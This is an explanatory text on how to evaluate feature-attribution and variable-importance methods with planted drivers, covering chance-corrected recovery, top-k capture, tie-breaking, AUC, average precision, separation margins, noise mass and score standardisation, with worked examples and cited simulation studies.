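Researchers often report raw scores without the chance level. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) examines the consequences in genetics. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA and helps switch genes on or off. Each factor tends to attach at a short characteristic sequence called a motif. A neural network predicts whether a given factor attaches within a window of 512 DNA letters, and an attribution method then scores every letter. The data are real, but the annotated motif serves as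 the answer key, much as a planted driver does in simulated data.

The metric, called recovery, resembles capture. If the motif has L letters, the researcher takes the stretch of L letters with the highest total attribution and measures what share of the motif it covers. In a window of N letters, a stretch placed at random covers on average

L / (N − L + 1)

of the motif. The stretch can start in N − L + 1 places. Unless the motif lies near the edge of the window, the overlaps from all these places add up to L² letters. Dividing by the number of places and by the motif's length gives the formula.

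Motif lengths for the 268 transcription factors in the study run from 6 to 21 letters, so the chance level runs from 0.0118 to 0.0427, a 3.6-fold difference that doesn't depend on the model. The true chance level is higher because the windows are centred on the places where the factors attach, so a method that always pointed to the middle of the window would do better than one that pointed at random. Han and Kim therefore also estimated chance levels from the actual positions of the motifs, which made them 1.6 to 2 times as high for the five transcription factors they studied in detail.

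An earlier study had sorted these five factors into three classes: good recovery for CTCF and MAX (its positive controls), degraded recovery for GATA1, and almost none for SP1 and TBP. Han and Kim trained new networks, scored the letters with Integrated Gradients, and corrected the results with the position-based chance levels.

| Factor | Earlier class | Recovery | Chance level | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
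| CTCF | positive control | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | resolution failure | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | positive control | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | complete failure | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | complete failure | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Han and Kim conclude that the factors fall into two classes rather than three, with three factors recovered above chance and two not recovered. GATA1, which had been classed as a failure, ranks second, above one of the positive controls. They warn against reading the small negative values as evidence that the method avoids the motif. A method that ignored the sequence would also produce values this close to zero.

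The correction explains only part of this. GATA1 is already second in the uncorrected column, and no score moves by more than 0.06. Han and Kim also read the earlier study's results off a published figure and divided them by the simple chance levels, which gave 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1. Multiplying back gives raw recoveries of roughly 0.59, 0.31 and 0.29, so GATA1 was close to MAX before any correction. The chance level makes more difference for the lowest scores. The same calculation gives SP1 and TBP raw recoveries of about 0.04, which is no better than guessing near the middle of the window.

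GATA1's second place is also less secure than it looks in the table. The first three training runs gave it corrected scores between 0.48 and 0.49, but two more gave 0.32 and 0.27, about the same as MAX. The gap between the three recovered factors and the other two held in every run.

The attribution method probably did not cause the poor results for SP1 and TBP, because these networks apparently did not need the motif. The TBP network gave random DNA a higher score (0.98) than real binding sites (0.75), so it can hardly have depended on the motif. For both factors, a simple classifier that used only short DNA "words" came much closer to the network's performance than it did for CTCF.

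Han and Kim found a similar problem with deletion tests, which assume that the prediction falls as the evidence disappears. The network for CTCF still predicted attachment, with a score of 0.60, when every letter was masked. Its deletion curve rose over much of its length, and the area under such a curve cannot measure how good an attribution is.

### Hit rates with a single driver

If there is only one driver, the hit rate, capture at k = 1 and full capture at k = 1 are equal. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) used a single-driver design in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. They generated signals of random noise, picked one frequency at random, and labelled each signal by whether that frequency was stronger than its median. They trained a small neural network to predict the label from the raw signal. They then rewrote the trained network as a function of frequencies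 and checked whether each attribution method gave the chosen frequency the highest score.

They repeated this on 500 simulated data sets. The error rate is 1 minus the hit rate, and the last column gives it as a number of data sets.

| Method | Error rate | Data sets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.4% | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.6% | 18 |
| SHAP | 4.0% | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.2% | 21 |

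Contextual decomposition splits the output of every layer into a part that comes from the chosen inputs and a part that comes from everything else. It did clearly better than the other three methods, which differed from each other by at most three data sets in 500. All four did far better than chance, since guessing would miss 90% of the time even with only ten frequencies to choose from. But the task was easy in one respect, because there was only one driver to find. Singh and colleagues call simulation a weaker form of reality check, and only when it captures reality well.

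Epifanio's simulation with one weak driver among five inputs was harder. The best method ranked the driver first in 69 of 100 data sets and among the top two in 84. The chance levels are 0.20 and 0.40, so the corrected scores are 0.61 and 0.73. Several other methods most often ranked the driver last, which is worse than guessing. A hit rate well below chance suggests a systematic bias toward the wrong inputs, and here the methods ranked an irrelevant input with 20 categories above the driver, which had two.

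### Full capture at many cutoffs

The same ranking can look like a complete failure or a complete success depending on the cutoff. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, avoided relying on a single cutoff by plotting full capture for every k from 2 to 10. They simulated 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants each. Two variants interacted to change disease risk in most scenarios, five had separate effects, and 93 had no effect. For each scenario, they ran 100 replicates and recorded how often both interacting variants were among the top k.

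They read a high value at k = 2 as a sign that the random forest had ranked the interacting pair above all other variants. If the value was high only at larger k, the forest had still detected the pair, but other variants masked it.

The five variants with separate effects are also drivers, but this metric does not count them. If a method ranked all seven drivers above the noise but in random order among themselves, the pair would take the first two places in only 1 of 21 replicates on average, but would always be in the top seven. When Wright and colleagues strengthened the five separate effects, tree impurity almost always ranked the pair below those five and above the noise, so full capture was close to 0 up to k = 6 and close to 1 at k = 7.

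Permutation importance captured the pair less often in most of the main scenarios. When the researchers raised the total number of variants to about 2,500, full capture was low for both methods.

Chance hardly affects these curves, because with 100 variants, guessing puts both members of the pair in the top ten in fewer than 1% of replicates. It matters much more in the second half of the study, where Wright and colleagues tested methods that score pairs of variants. To save computing time, they left out every pair that contained a noise variant. The remaining seven variants form only 21 pairs, so a random ranking would put the correct pair in the top ten 48% of the time, compared with 0.2% if all 4,950 pairs were ranked. Removing irrelevant inputs before ranking raises the chance level, so it has to be recalculated.

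Capturing two interacting variants also does not show that they interact. Tree impurity and permutation importance both captured the pair more often when the variants had separate effects and no interaction than when they had only an interaction. Wright and colleagues use "detect" only for recognising the interaction itself, which scores for single inputs cannot do.

### What the metrics leave out

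A hit depends only on the top-ranked input, so a method that ranked X1 first and the other two drivers last would still have a perfect hit rate. Hits also become easier as the number of drivers grows. With seven drivers among ten inputs, random guessing succeeds 70% of the time.

Capture covers all the drivers, but it does not depend on their order within the top k or on how far down the list a missing driver is. Model A ranks X3 fourth, and its capture at k = 3 would be the same if it had ranked X3 tenth. Capture also gives every driver equal weight. At a correlation of 0.9 in the linear design of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, S has four times the conditional importance of R, but missing either one lowers capture by a third.

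Setting k equal to r also uses information that an analyst with real data does not have, so a method can do well at k = r without showing the analyst where to cut the list. For methods that set their own cutoff, recall alone can be very misleading. One selection procedure in Epifanio's simulation kept the driver in 80 of 100 data sets, but in all 80 it kept every input. In the other 20, it dropped the driver and kept the four irrelevant inputs.

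All three metrics use only the order of the scores, so they don't measure the size of the gap between drivers and irrelevant inputs.

### Ties and column order

The metrics depend on ranking inputs by score, but many methods give several inputs exactly the same score. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (Milletich, Downes and colleagues, 2026) ranks inputs by their splits in decision trees, so an input that no tree uses scores zero. With hundreds of inputs and few splits, much of the list can be tied. The lasso also produces ties at zero.

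Ties also occur at the top of the list. Some of the methods that Milletich and colleagues compare rank inputs by a permutation p-value. To calculate it, they shuffle the outcome B times and count how often the association in the shuffled data is at least as strong as in the real data. Their version has a minimum of 1/(B + 1). With 99 shuffles, every input whose real association is stronger than in all the shuffles gets 0.01, so these inputs tie even if their associations differ in strength.

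Sorting software often leaves tied inputs in column order. This is a problem in simulations because researchers tend to put the drivers first. If a broken method gives all ten inputs in the example a score of zero and the software keeps the column order, the top three are the drivers X1, X2 and X3, so the method gets a perfect hit rate and perfect capture. It would score zero on both if the drivers were in the last three columns.

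One remedy is to break ties at random. Another is to calculate the average result over all possible ways of breaking them. Suppose a drivers rank above the tied group, m places in the top k remain for the group, and the group has t inputs, of which d are drivers. The expected number of drivers in the top k is then

a + m × d/t

If a method gives X1, one of the three drivers, a positive score and the other nine inputs zero, breaking ties at random puts an average of 1 + 2 × 2/9 = 1.44 drivers in the top three, for an average capture of 0.48. Breaking ties by column order would give a capture of 1 if the drivers were in the first three columns.

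Epifanio gives tied inputs the average of the ranks they share. This works well for comparing ranks but not for capture. The nine tied inputs would all have rank 6, so none would be in the top three, and capture would fall to 1/3.

In *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, a study of the causes of alarms in industrial systems, Takada and Shingaki (2026) break one method's ties alphabetically by feature name. This is reproducible, but it is fair only if the names are unrelated to the features' roles. Alphabetical order also places X10 before X2, which is easy to overlook.

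Column order can matter even when the final scores differ. If two inputs offer equally good splits, a tree-building algorithm may choose the first one it checked, and that input then gets the credit. Milletich and colleagues' algorithm breaks such ties at random. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's design randomly assigns roles to columns, which protects more generally, but only on average over many replicates. In a single replicate, a bias toward early columns can still decide the result.

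### Average rank and the shortest complete list

Several studies avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting average ranks. If a method ranks all the drivers first, the drivers average (r + 1)/2 and the irrelevant inputs average (p + r + 1)/2. With ten inputs and three drivers, these averages are 2 and 7, and guessing gives 5.5 for both groups. Model A's drivers have ranks 1, 2 and 4, an average of 2.33.

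Alakus, Larocque and Labbe's *Covariance regression with random forests* (2023) used this measure for a random forest that predicts how strongly several outcomes vary together. They added five noise variables and compared the average ranks of the important and noise variables, with training sets of 50 to 1,000 cases. The important variables ranked higher in every setting, and the gap widened as the training set grew.

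The average rank of each input gives more detail than capture. Another of Epifanio's simulations has twelve inputs, of which four are equally important, two are weaker and six have no effect. A perfect method would give these groups average ranks of 2.5, 5.5 and 9.5. The best method gave each of the four strongest drivers an average rank of about 3, and most of the inputs with no effect about 9. One input with no effect is highly correlated with three drivers, and its average rank was 6.8. The two weaker drivers are equally important, but the one correlated with other drivers had an average rank of 5.5, while the uncorrelated one had 7.5.

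*Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) compares two correlated drivers with an equally important, uncorrelated control input, using 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. As the correlation rose, permutation importance in random forests ranked the correlated drivers too high.

Average ranks also do not depend on the units of the scores, which is why *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses them. In that paper the most important input has the highest number, whereas Alakus and colleagues give it rank 1, so readers should check which way the ranks run.

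An average can hide one badly misplaced driver. A stricter measure is the rank of the lowest-ranked driver, which is also the length of the shortest top-ranked list that contains every driver. This rank is 4 for Model A and 3 for Model B, and guessing gives r(p + 1)/(r + 1), or 8.25, on average. Full capture at k is the share of replicates in which this rank is k or less, so a curve like those of Wright and colleagues shows the rank's whole distribution.

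Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, report both this length and the proportion of true predictors in the top k. One of their designs has up to 1,000 inputs and four drivers. The fourth driver has the largest coefficient, but its correlations with the other three exactly cancel its own effect, so it is uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppose a method ranks 1,000 inputs by their exact correlation with the outcome. The first three drivers take the top three places, and the fourth ties with the 996 irrelevant inputs. Capture at k = 4 is then about 0.75, but the shortest list containing all four drivers has 502 inputs on average if ties are broken at random.

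Chang and Chen found the same kind of disagreement in their experiments. With 1,000 inputs and only 100 cases, a fairly high proportion of the inputs that the better methods ranked near the top were true predictors. But the lists still had to be long to include the suppressed driver or, in another design, a weak driver that Chang and Chen had added.

### Planted drivers and reference rankings

In a simulation, a researcher can check a top-k list against either the inputs they planted or a reference ranking, which they get by calculating the true importance of every input under some definition. Takada and Shingaki use "recall" for comparison with a known set of changes and "top-k agreement" for comparison with the top of a reference ranking.

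The two keys can give different results. Suppose the outcome is S + 0.5V plus noise, where S and V are independent drivers with variance 1, and P is a proxy whose correlation with S is 0.9. The marginal importances are 1 for S, 0.81 for P and 0.25 for V. A method that perfectly measures marginal importance ranks S first and P second. Its top-2 agreement with the reference ranking is 100%, but its top two features include only one of the two drivers.

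Takada and Shingaki designed their main simulation so that the two keys match. In each of 30 simulated systems of 100 variables, they planted ten changes that affect the alarm score and ten decoy changes that do not. Five of the relevant changes are in how variables respond to one another, and five are in the random disturbances. In every system, the ten relevant changes fill the top ten places of the exact reference ranking.

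Their method had to find the changes from a small number of measurements taken after the alarm. With 20 measurements, its top five included 21% of the five changed responses, and with 100 it included 69%. Guessing would capture 5%. For the changed disturbances, capture reached 52%, but the total error in those scores was about four times the size of the true scores. A good top-k list therefore does not imply that the scores are accurate. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen separately measure whether a method finds the right inputs, whether it orders them correctly, and whether it gets their relative sizes right.

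A ranking from another attribution method is a much weaker reference than the known drivers, since both methods may make the same mistake. Han and Kim take the 20 highest-scored letters from each of two methods in a 512-letter window, then divide the number of letters on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists score 0.02 on this measure, so a score of 0.5 is well above chance.

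On real data, researchers often measure instead how well a model predicts using only the top k inputs. Milletich and colleagues do this with lists of 5 to 100 inputs. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) applies the same test to simulated data, adding the inputs one by one in ranked order and recording how the classification error falls. Researchers can run this test without knowing r or the drivers, but finding a useful proxy counts in a method's favor as readily as finding a driver. In the example with S, V and P, a model with only P explains more of the outcome than a model with only V.

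## How far apart are the scores of relevant and irrelevant inputs?

In the invented example, the driver X1 has the highest score in both Model A and Model B, so each has a perfect hit rate in that replicate. X1 scores about four times as high as the highest-scoring irrelevant input in Model A (50 against 12), but only one and a half times as high in Model B (0.30 against 0.20). However, Model A is the only one in which an irrelevant input scores higher than a driver.

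An analyst with real data sees only the scores and has to guess how high a score must be to indicate a driver. A wide gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant inputs makes that guess easier, and it makes slightly different data less likely to reverse the order of the two groups. Researchers often call this gap a separation margin, but the term has no agreed definition, so a study has to state its own.

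### Two kinds of margin

The mean margin is the average score of the drivers minus the average score of the irrelevant inputs. Model A's drivers average 30 and its irrelevant inputs average 5.71, so the mean margin is 24.29. For Model B, the averages are 0.280 and 0.151, so the mean margin is 0.129.

The worst-case margin is the lowest driver score minus the highest irrelevant score. It is 10 − 12 = −2 for Model A and 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 for Model B. A positive margin means every driver outscores every irrelevant input. If there are no proxies, this is the same as full capture with k set to the number of drivers, but the margin also measures the size of the gap between the two groups. Model B's gap is small, narrower than the spread among its irrelevant scores, which run from 0.10 to 0.20.

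Similar terms have other meanings elsewhere. In research on Relief, an older family of scoring methods, "separability" means the worst-case margin. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses the word for how little the scores of two neighbouring inputs in a ranking overlap across many runs of the attribution. This measure needs no planted drivers. On two of the paper's four data sets, SHAP gave practically identical scores in every run and so reached the maximum of 1 for every pair of neighbours. A method that gave the same wrong scores in every run would also reach the maximum.

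*Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (2022) compares inputs informally by averaging each one's chi-squared score, a measure of its association with the outcome, over ten runs. The relevant inputs scored far above the irrelevant ones with 50 cases, but the gap was much smaller with 20. This is expected, because a relevant input's chi-squared score grows with the number of cases, while the random scatter of the irrelevant scores stays about the same. With a correlation coefficient, the average gap would stay steady and the scores would scatter more in the smaller sample. Separation is harder with fewer cases under either measure, but the mean margin shrinks only for chi-squared. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how much the scores vary.

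In the same paper, the scores separated relevant inputs from irrelevant ones but not from redundant and correlated ones, so the margin depends on the comparison group. If a design includes such proxies, the researcher has to decide whether to count them as drivers, irrelevant inputs or neither before calculating the margin.

### AUC and average precision

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen driver outscores a randomly chosen irrelevant input, with ties counting as half. Li and Melikechi (2026) draw the curve in *Just Add Noise*, a study of importance scores from tree models, by lowering a cutoff through the list of scores and recording the shares of drivers and of irrelevant inputs above it.

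The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a driver and an irrelevant input. Model A orders all of them correctly except X3 and X4, so its AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. Model B's is 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average for any number of inputs. AUC is really the average rank of the drivers on another scale. With r drivers among p inputs and no ties,

AUC = 1 − (average driver rank − (r + 1)/2) / (p − r)

For Model A, this is 1 − (2.33 − 2)/7, which is again 0.95.

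AUC gives every pair the same weight, so it can be high even when the top of the list contains no drivers. Suppose three drivers rank 20th, 21st and 22nd among 1,000 inputs. Each outscores 978 of the 997 irrelevant inputs, so the AUC is 0.98, but an analyst who followed up the first 19 inputs would find no drivers.

Average precision gives more weight to the top. The researcher goes down the list and, at each driver, notes the share of drivers among the inputs so far. The average of these shares is the average precision:

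average precision = (1/r) × (1/n₁ + 2/n₂ + … + r/nᵣ)

where n₁ is the rank of the highest-ranked driver, n₂ the rank of the next, and so on. Model A's drivers have ranks 1, 2 and 4, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. Model B's is 1. The three drivers in places 20 to 22 get only 0.09.

AUC and average precision use more of the ranking than top-k capture does, so a good result is harder to reach by luck. Guessing matches or beats Model A on capture at k = 3 in 22 of 120 replicates, but it does so on AUC or average precision in only 2.

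### Noise mass

Noise mass is the share of the total absolute attribution that goes to irrelevant inputs, so lower is better. Model A gives them 40 of its 130 points, a noise mass of 0.31. Model B gives them 1.06 out of 1.90, or 0.56. Shuffling either model's scores among the ten inputs would produce an average noise mass of 0.70, since seven of the inputs are irrelevant.

For local methods, researchers usually calculate this share for each prediction and then average it. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) reports its complement, the share of attribution that falls on planted features. The data are small images with a T-shaped or L-shaped block on a noisy background. One reason for choosing this measure is that a network may need only some of a block's pixels, and noise mass does not penalise a correct explanation for highlighting only those. The drawback is that a method gets a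 perfect result if it puts all its attribution on one pixel of the block, even when the network uses the whole block.

Noise mass is also the same whether misplaced attribution lands just beside the block or in the far corner of the image. The earth mover's distance, another metric that Clark and colleagues use, is smaller for the near miss. It is the least effort needed to move the attribution onto the true pixels, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. It makes sense for pixels and moments in time, but not for the columns of a table, which have no natural distance between them.

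### When the metrics disagree

The table shows the results for the worked example. The last column gives the average results after shuffling the scores among the inputs.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 24.29 | 0.129 | 0 |
| Worst-case margin | −2 | 0.06 | negative in 119 of 120 cases |
| AUC | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 1 | 0.45 |
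| Noise mass | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

In Model B, every driver scores higher than every irrelevant input, but the irrelevant inputs still receive more than half of the total attribution. The average driver scores only 1.85 times as much as the average irrelevant input. With seven irrelevant inputs and three drivers, that ratio would have to exceed 7/3 for the drivers to receive most of the total. Model A's ratio is 5.25. Its one mistake involves two fairly low scores, so it hardly affects the totals.

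Model B is better for an analyst who needs a shortlist of inputs to study further. If the analyst plans to show the scores as shares of a whole, Model A would mislead readers less.

The same conflict occurs in real tests, such as the benchmark in *AGOP-IxG*, where top-k precision and noise mass favour different methods on the linear data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen report both kinds of metric for their simulations, and call noise mass "off-support mass". They count an input as noise only if its true importance is zero under the definition in use, so a proxy's score can be noise under one definition but not another.

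In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's linear scenarios, LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, captured 92% of the inputs with positive marginal importance, but its noise mass was 0.52, against 0.03 for TabPFN-3, one of the tabular foundation models. Negative scores probably explain part of LightGBM's high noise mass. To measure marginal importance, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen fitted a model to each input alone, using the number of trees they had tuned for all the inputs together. Such a model can overfit so badly that it predicts worse than a constant, which gives the input a negative score. A negative score correctly puts an irrelevant input at the bottom of the ranking and widens the mean margin. But noise mass uses absolute values, so a score of −3 adds as much to it as a score of 3.

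A model can also have low noise mass and still rank inputs poorly. For conditional importance in the nonlinear scenarios, the elastic net (a linear model related to the lasso) had less noise mass than XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, at 0.13 against 0.18. But it captured only 52% of the important inputs, while XGBoost captured 90%. A model that assigns almost all importance to one or two drivers will have little noise mass, however many other drivers it misses.

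Noise mass is uninformative or undefined in two situations. If every score is zero, calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. This happened to the elastic net in 262 of 600 replicates with interactions. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen left those replicates out, so the reported average covers only replicates with at least one nonzero score. The other situation is a design in which no input has any true importance, as with marginal importance when the drivers act only through interactions. Any nonzero score then gives a noise mass of 1. For this case, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen instead divide the total absolute score by the variance of the outcome. The result was 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 6.5 for XGBoost, while noise mass would have been 1 for both.

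### What a change of units does

Model A's mean margin is almost 200 times Model B's, but this comparison means nothing. If the software had printed Model B's scores in thousandths, its mean margin would be 129, about five times Model A's. The sizes of the margins need a common scale before anyone compares them across models. The other metrics do not depend on the units:

| | Multiply all scores by a positive number | Add a number to all scores | Any change that keeps the order |
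|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and average precision | same | same | same |
| Sign of the worst-case margin | same | same | same |
| Size of either margin | changes | same | can change |
| Noise mass | same | changes | can change |

Noise mass stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a positive constant, but it changes when a constant is added to them. Subtracting each model's lowest score from all its scores reduces the noise mass from 0.31 to 0.24 for Model A and from 0.56 to 0.40 for Model B, but leaves the ranking and the margins unchanged. For permutation importance, zero has a clear meaning, because shuffling an input that the model ignores does not change the error. Tree impurity scores are never negative, so chance splits can only raise an irrelevant input's score. Some of the noise mass is then a baseline that all inputs share.

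Squaring the scores also keeps their order if they are all positive, but it reduces the noise mass to 0.08 for Model A and 0.41 for Model B. Before comparing two methods on noise mass, a researcher should therefore check whether one reports importance on a squared scale, such as variance, and the other on the original scale of the outcome.

### One strong driver can hide a missed one

A single very high score can dominate the mean margin. Suppose a third model, C, has the same scores as Model A for the irrelevant inputs, but a score of 500 for X1 and zero for the other two drivers.

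| Metric | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 24.29 | 160.95 |
| Worst-case margin | −2 | −12 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Noise mass | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Model C misses two of the three drivers and ranks both below every irrelevant input. Its mean margin is still more than six times Model A's, in the same units, and its noise mass is much lower. Only the worst-case margin and the ranking metrics reveal the problem. The AUC of 0.33 is worse than guessing. Average precision is still slightly above its chance level of 0.45 because it gives so much weight to the top-ranked input, which is a driver.

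This can easily happen, since planted drivers often differ in strength and a model with few training rows may learn only the strongest. Replacing the drivers' average score with their median helps a little. In Model C the median driver score is 0, and subtracting the irrelevant inputs' median score of 5 gives −5. But the median score of three drivers would not change if the model missed only the weakest.

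The worst-case margin has the opposite weakness, because it depends on just two inputs. A method that ranks 19 of 20 drivers perfectly and misses the last can have the same worst-case margin as a method that misses all 20.

### More irrelevant inputs, smaller worst-case margin

Adding irrelevant inputs tends to lower the worst-case margin even if the method treats each input exactly as before. Irrelevant inputs rarely score exactly zero, because the data are finite, and the highest of many random scores is usually larger than the highest of a few.

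Suppose the scores of irrelevant inputs vary independently around 0 with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and three drivers always score 3. The highest of 10 irrelevant scores is 1.54 on average, the highest of 100 is 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. The following averages result:

| Irrelevant inputs | Mean margin | Worst-case margin | Replicates with perfect separation | AUC | Average precision | Noise mass |
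|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.46 | 99% | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.49 | 87% | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | −0.24 | 26% | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

When more irrelevant inputs are added, the mean margin and AUC do not change, because both describe a typical irrelevant input. The worst-case margin falls because it depends on the most extreme irrelevant input. Noise mass rises even faster, since a thousand small scores add up to far more than three large ones. In a real test, the driver scores may also fall, because a model has more trouble finding the drivers among many irrelevant inputs, and AUC would then drop too.

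The worst-case margin correctly reflects that an analyst who has to search 1,000 inputs will see some irrelevant ones near the top. But neither a worst-case margin nor a noise mass from a design with 10 inputs can be compared directly with one from a design with 1,000. Both depend on how many irrelevant inputs the researcher scores, which can be fewer than the data contain. In scenarios with 50 inputs and 200 training rows, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen applied LOCO to only 10 of the 30 irrelevant inputs to save computing time. They warn that the noise mass in these scenarios is not equivalent to one calculated from all 50 inputs.

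Having more drivers also reduces the worst-case margin, because the lowest of many driver scores is usually lower than the lowest of a few.

### Average precision and the share of drivers

The average precision expected by chance depends on the number of drivers, r, and the total number of inputs, p. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that for short lists it is higher than r/p, the value many researchers use. If two of five items are relevant, the average over all ten possible arrangements is 0.593, whereas r/p is 0.40.

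Bestgen provides a short program for the exact value, which also follows from a simple argument. Under guessing, a driver is equally likely to have any rank n. On average, (r − 1)(n − 1)/(p − 1) of the other drivers lie above it, so the expected precision at that point is one plus this number, divided by n. Averaging over all ranks gives

chance level = (1/p) × [H + (r − 1)(p − H)/(p − 1)]

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/p. For three drivers among ten inputs, H is 2.93 and the chance level is 0.45. For seven drivers among ten inputs it is 0.76, and for three among fifty only 0.13. An average precision of 0.60 would be poor in the second design and impressive in the third.

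Average precision is usually corrected for chance in the same way as capture. The correction lowers Model A's average precision from 0.92 to 0.85. Using r/p = 0.30 as the chance level would give 0.88, and guessing would appear to score 0.21 instead of 0. Bestgen found that the error from using r/p falls below 0.01 for lists of at least 600 items, so the approximation is accurate enough for most images but not for small tables.

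Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, needed such a correction because the share of relevant moments differed within a single data set. They planted patterns in series of 150 moments, and in half of their data sets the pattern covered 30 moments in one class and 60 in the other. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, and took the share of relevant moments as the chance level. A raw score of 0.50 would therefore become 0.375 for the short pattern and 0.17 for the long one. After the correction, the class with the longer or stronger pattern still scored higher in seven of eight data sets, so having more moments to find did not fully explain its advantage.

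AUC needs no correction for the share of drivers, but some researchers rescale it so that guessing scores 0. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which ranks genes, uses a different curve, the number of relevant genes found at each depth of the list, and rescales the area under it so that a random ranking scores 0 and the best possible ranking scores 1. If the curve covers the whole list, the result equals 2 × AUC − 1, which would be 0.90 for Model A.

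### What to report

A study should report at least one ranking metric together with a margin. AUC and average precision can be compared across models whose scores have different units, and average precision is the better choice if the analyst will look only at the top of a long list. The worst-case margin measures how close the method came to a mistake, or how bad the mistake was. Noise mass is worth including if readers will interpret the scores as shares. Readers also need the numbers of drivers and irrelevant inputs to interpret several of these metrics.

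The mean worst-case margin over replicates can hide failures, so it needs to be reported with the share of replicates in which that margin is positive. Suppose one method has a worst-case margin of 0.10 in every replicate, while another has 0.30 in eight replicates out of ten and −0.70 in the other two. Both average 0.10, but the second method fails to separate the drivers in two replicates, so its share is 80%, compared with 100% for the first.

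Li and Melikechi report the standard deviation of AUC over 100 trials next to each mean. This helps, but AUC cannot exceed 1, so for a good method most replicates lie close to 1 and a few lie far below it. The median and the lowest tenth of the replicates describe such results better than the mean and standard deviation. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives the mean and variance that guessing would produce when average precision covers only the top k places, so a researcher can check whether a result lies outside the range that guessing would usually produce.

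## Why must scores be standardised before models are compared?

In the invented example, Model A's mean margin is about 189 times Model B's (24.29 against 0.129), but the margins are in different units. There are several ways to put the scores on a common scale, and they don't all favour the same model.

### Where the differences in scale come from

The simplest reason scores differ in scale is that the outcomes are in different units. If an analyst converts house prices from dollars to thousands of dollars and refits the same model, the SHAP values shrink by a factor of 1,000, and permutation importance based on squared error shrinks by a factor of a million.

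For yes-or-no outcomes, SHAP values can be in units of probability or of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no"). In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems*, Ombiro and Shibwabo (2026) compared seven classifiers that detect shade on solar panels. The software returned log-odds for two classifiers and probabilities for the other five, so Ombiro and Shibwabo compared each input's share of the model's total instead of the raw values. On this scale, panel-side voltage ranked first for four of the seven models.

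Shares have no unit, but using them doesn't turn log-odds into probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the log-odds start at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if they start at 4, so no single factor converts one into the other. It is better to explain the same output for every model from the start, as Ombiro and Shibwabo plan to do in future work, but even that may not be enough. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains the log-odds of a logistic regression and the corresponding output of a neural network, and still treats only rankings within each model as comparable. Both outputs are formally log-odds, but an overconfident model produces larger ones.

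Scores that measure a change in prediction error depend on the error measure. A drop in accuracy cannot exceed 1, while a rise in squared error has no upper limit. These scores also depend on how much variance there is to explain. Shapley importances, for example, add up to the variance that the inputs explain together. In the linear ten-input design of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, this total rises from 1.5 to 1.95 as the correlation within the pairs of inputs goes from 0 to 0.9, although the coefficients stay the same. Dividing this total by the variance of the outcome gives 0.8 in both cases.

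The outcome's variance is a good divisor because it comes from the data, not from the model's own scores. If two models predict the same outcome and the researcher measures their errors the same way, their scores already share a unit, so the raw margins are comparable. If one model has learned only half as much as the other, its scores are then smaller, as they should be.

Sign conventions differ too. The global SHAP score is usually the average of the absolute local values, but *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* averages the signed values. If an input raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount, its signed average is zero, but its absolute average could be very high. When the sign gives the direction of an effect, a researcher who wants to measure importance should take absolute values before calculating a margin. But with permutation importance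 or LOCO, a negative score means the input appeared to make predictions worse, so taking its absolute value would make noise look like importance.

Some scores have no natural common unit. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) uses data with planted drivers to compare a pretrained network's attention scores (the weights it places on each input) with a random forest's impurity-based scores. It compares the two models on top-k capture, which depends only on the order of the scores, and plots average driver and noise scores only for the network.

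### Scaling the inputs is a separate step

Researchers also use "standardising" to mean subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before fitting the model. This matters for methods that use coefficients as scores, since the coefficient for height is 100 times as large when height is measured in metres rather than centimetres. After standardisation, each coefficient refers to a change of one standard deviation in its input, so the coefficients within one model are easier to compare.

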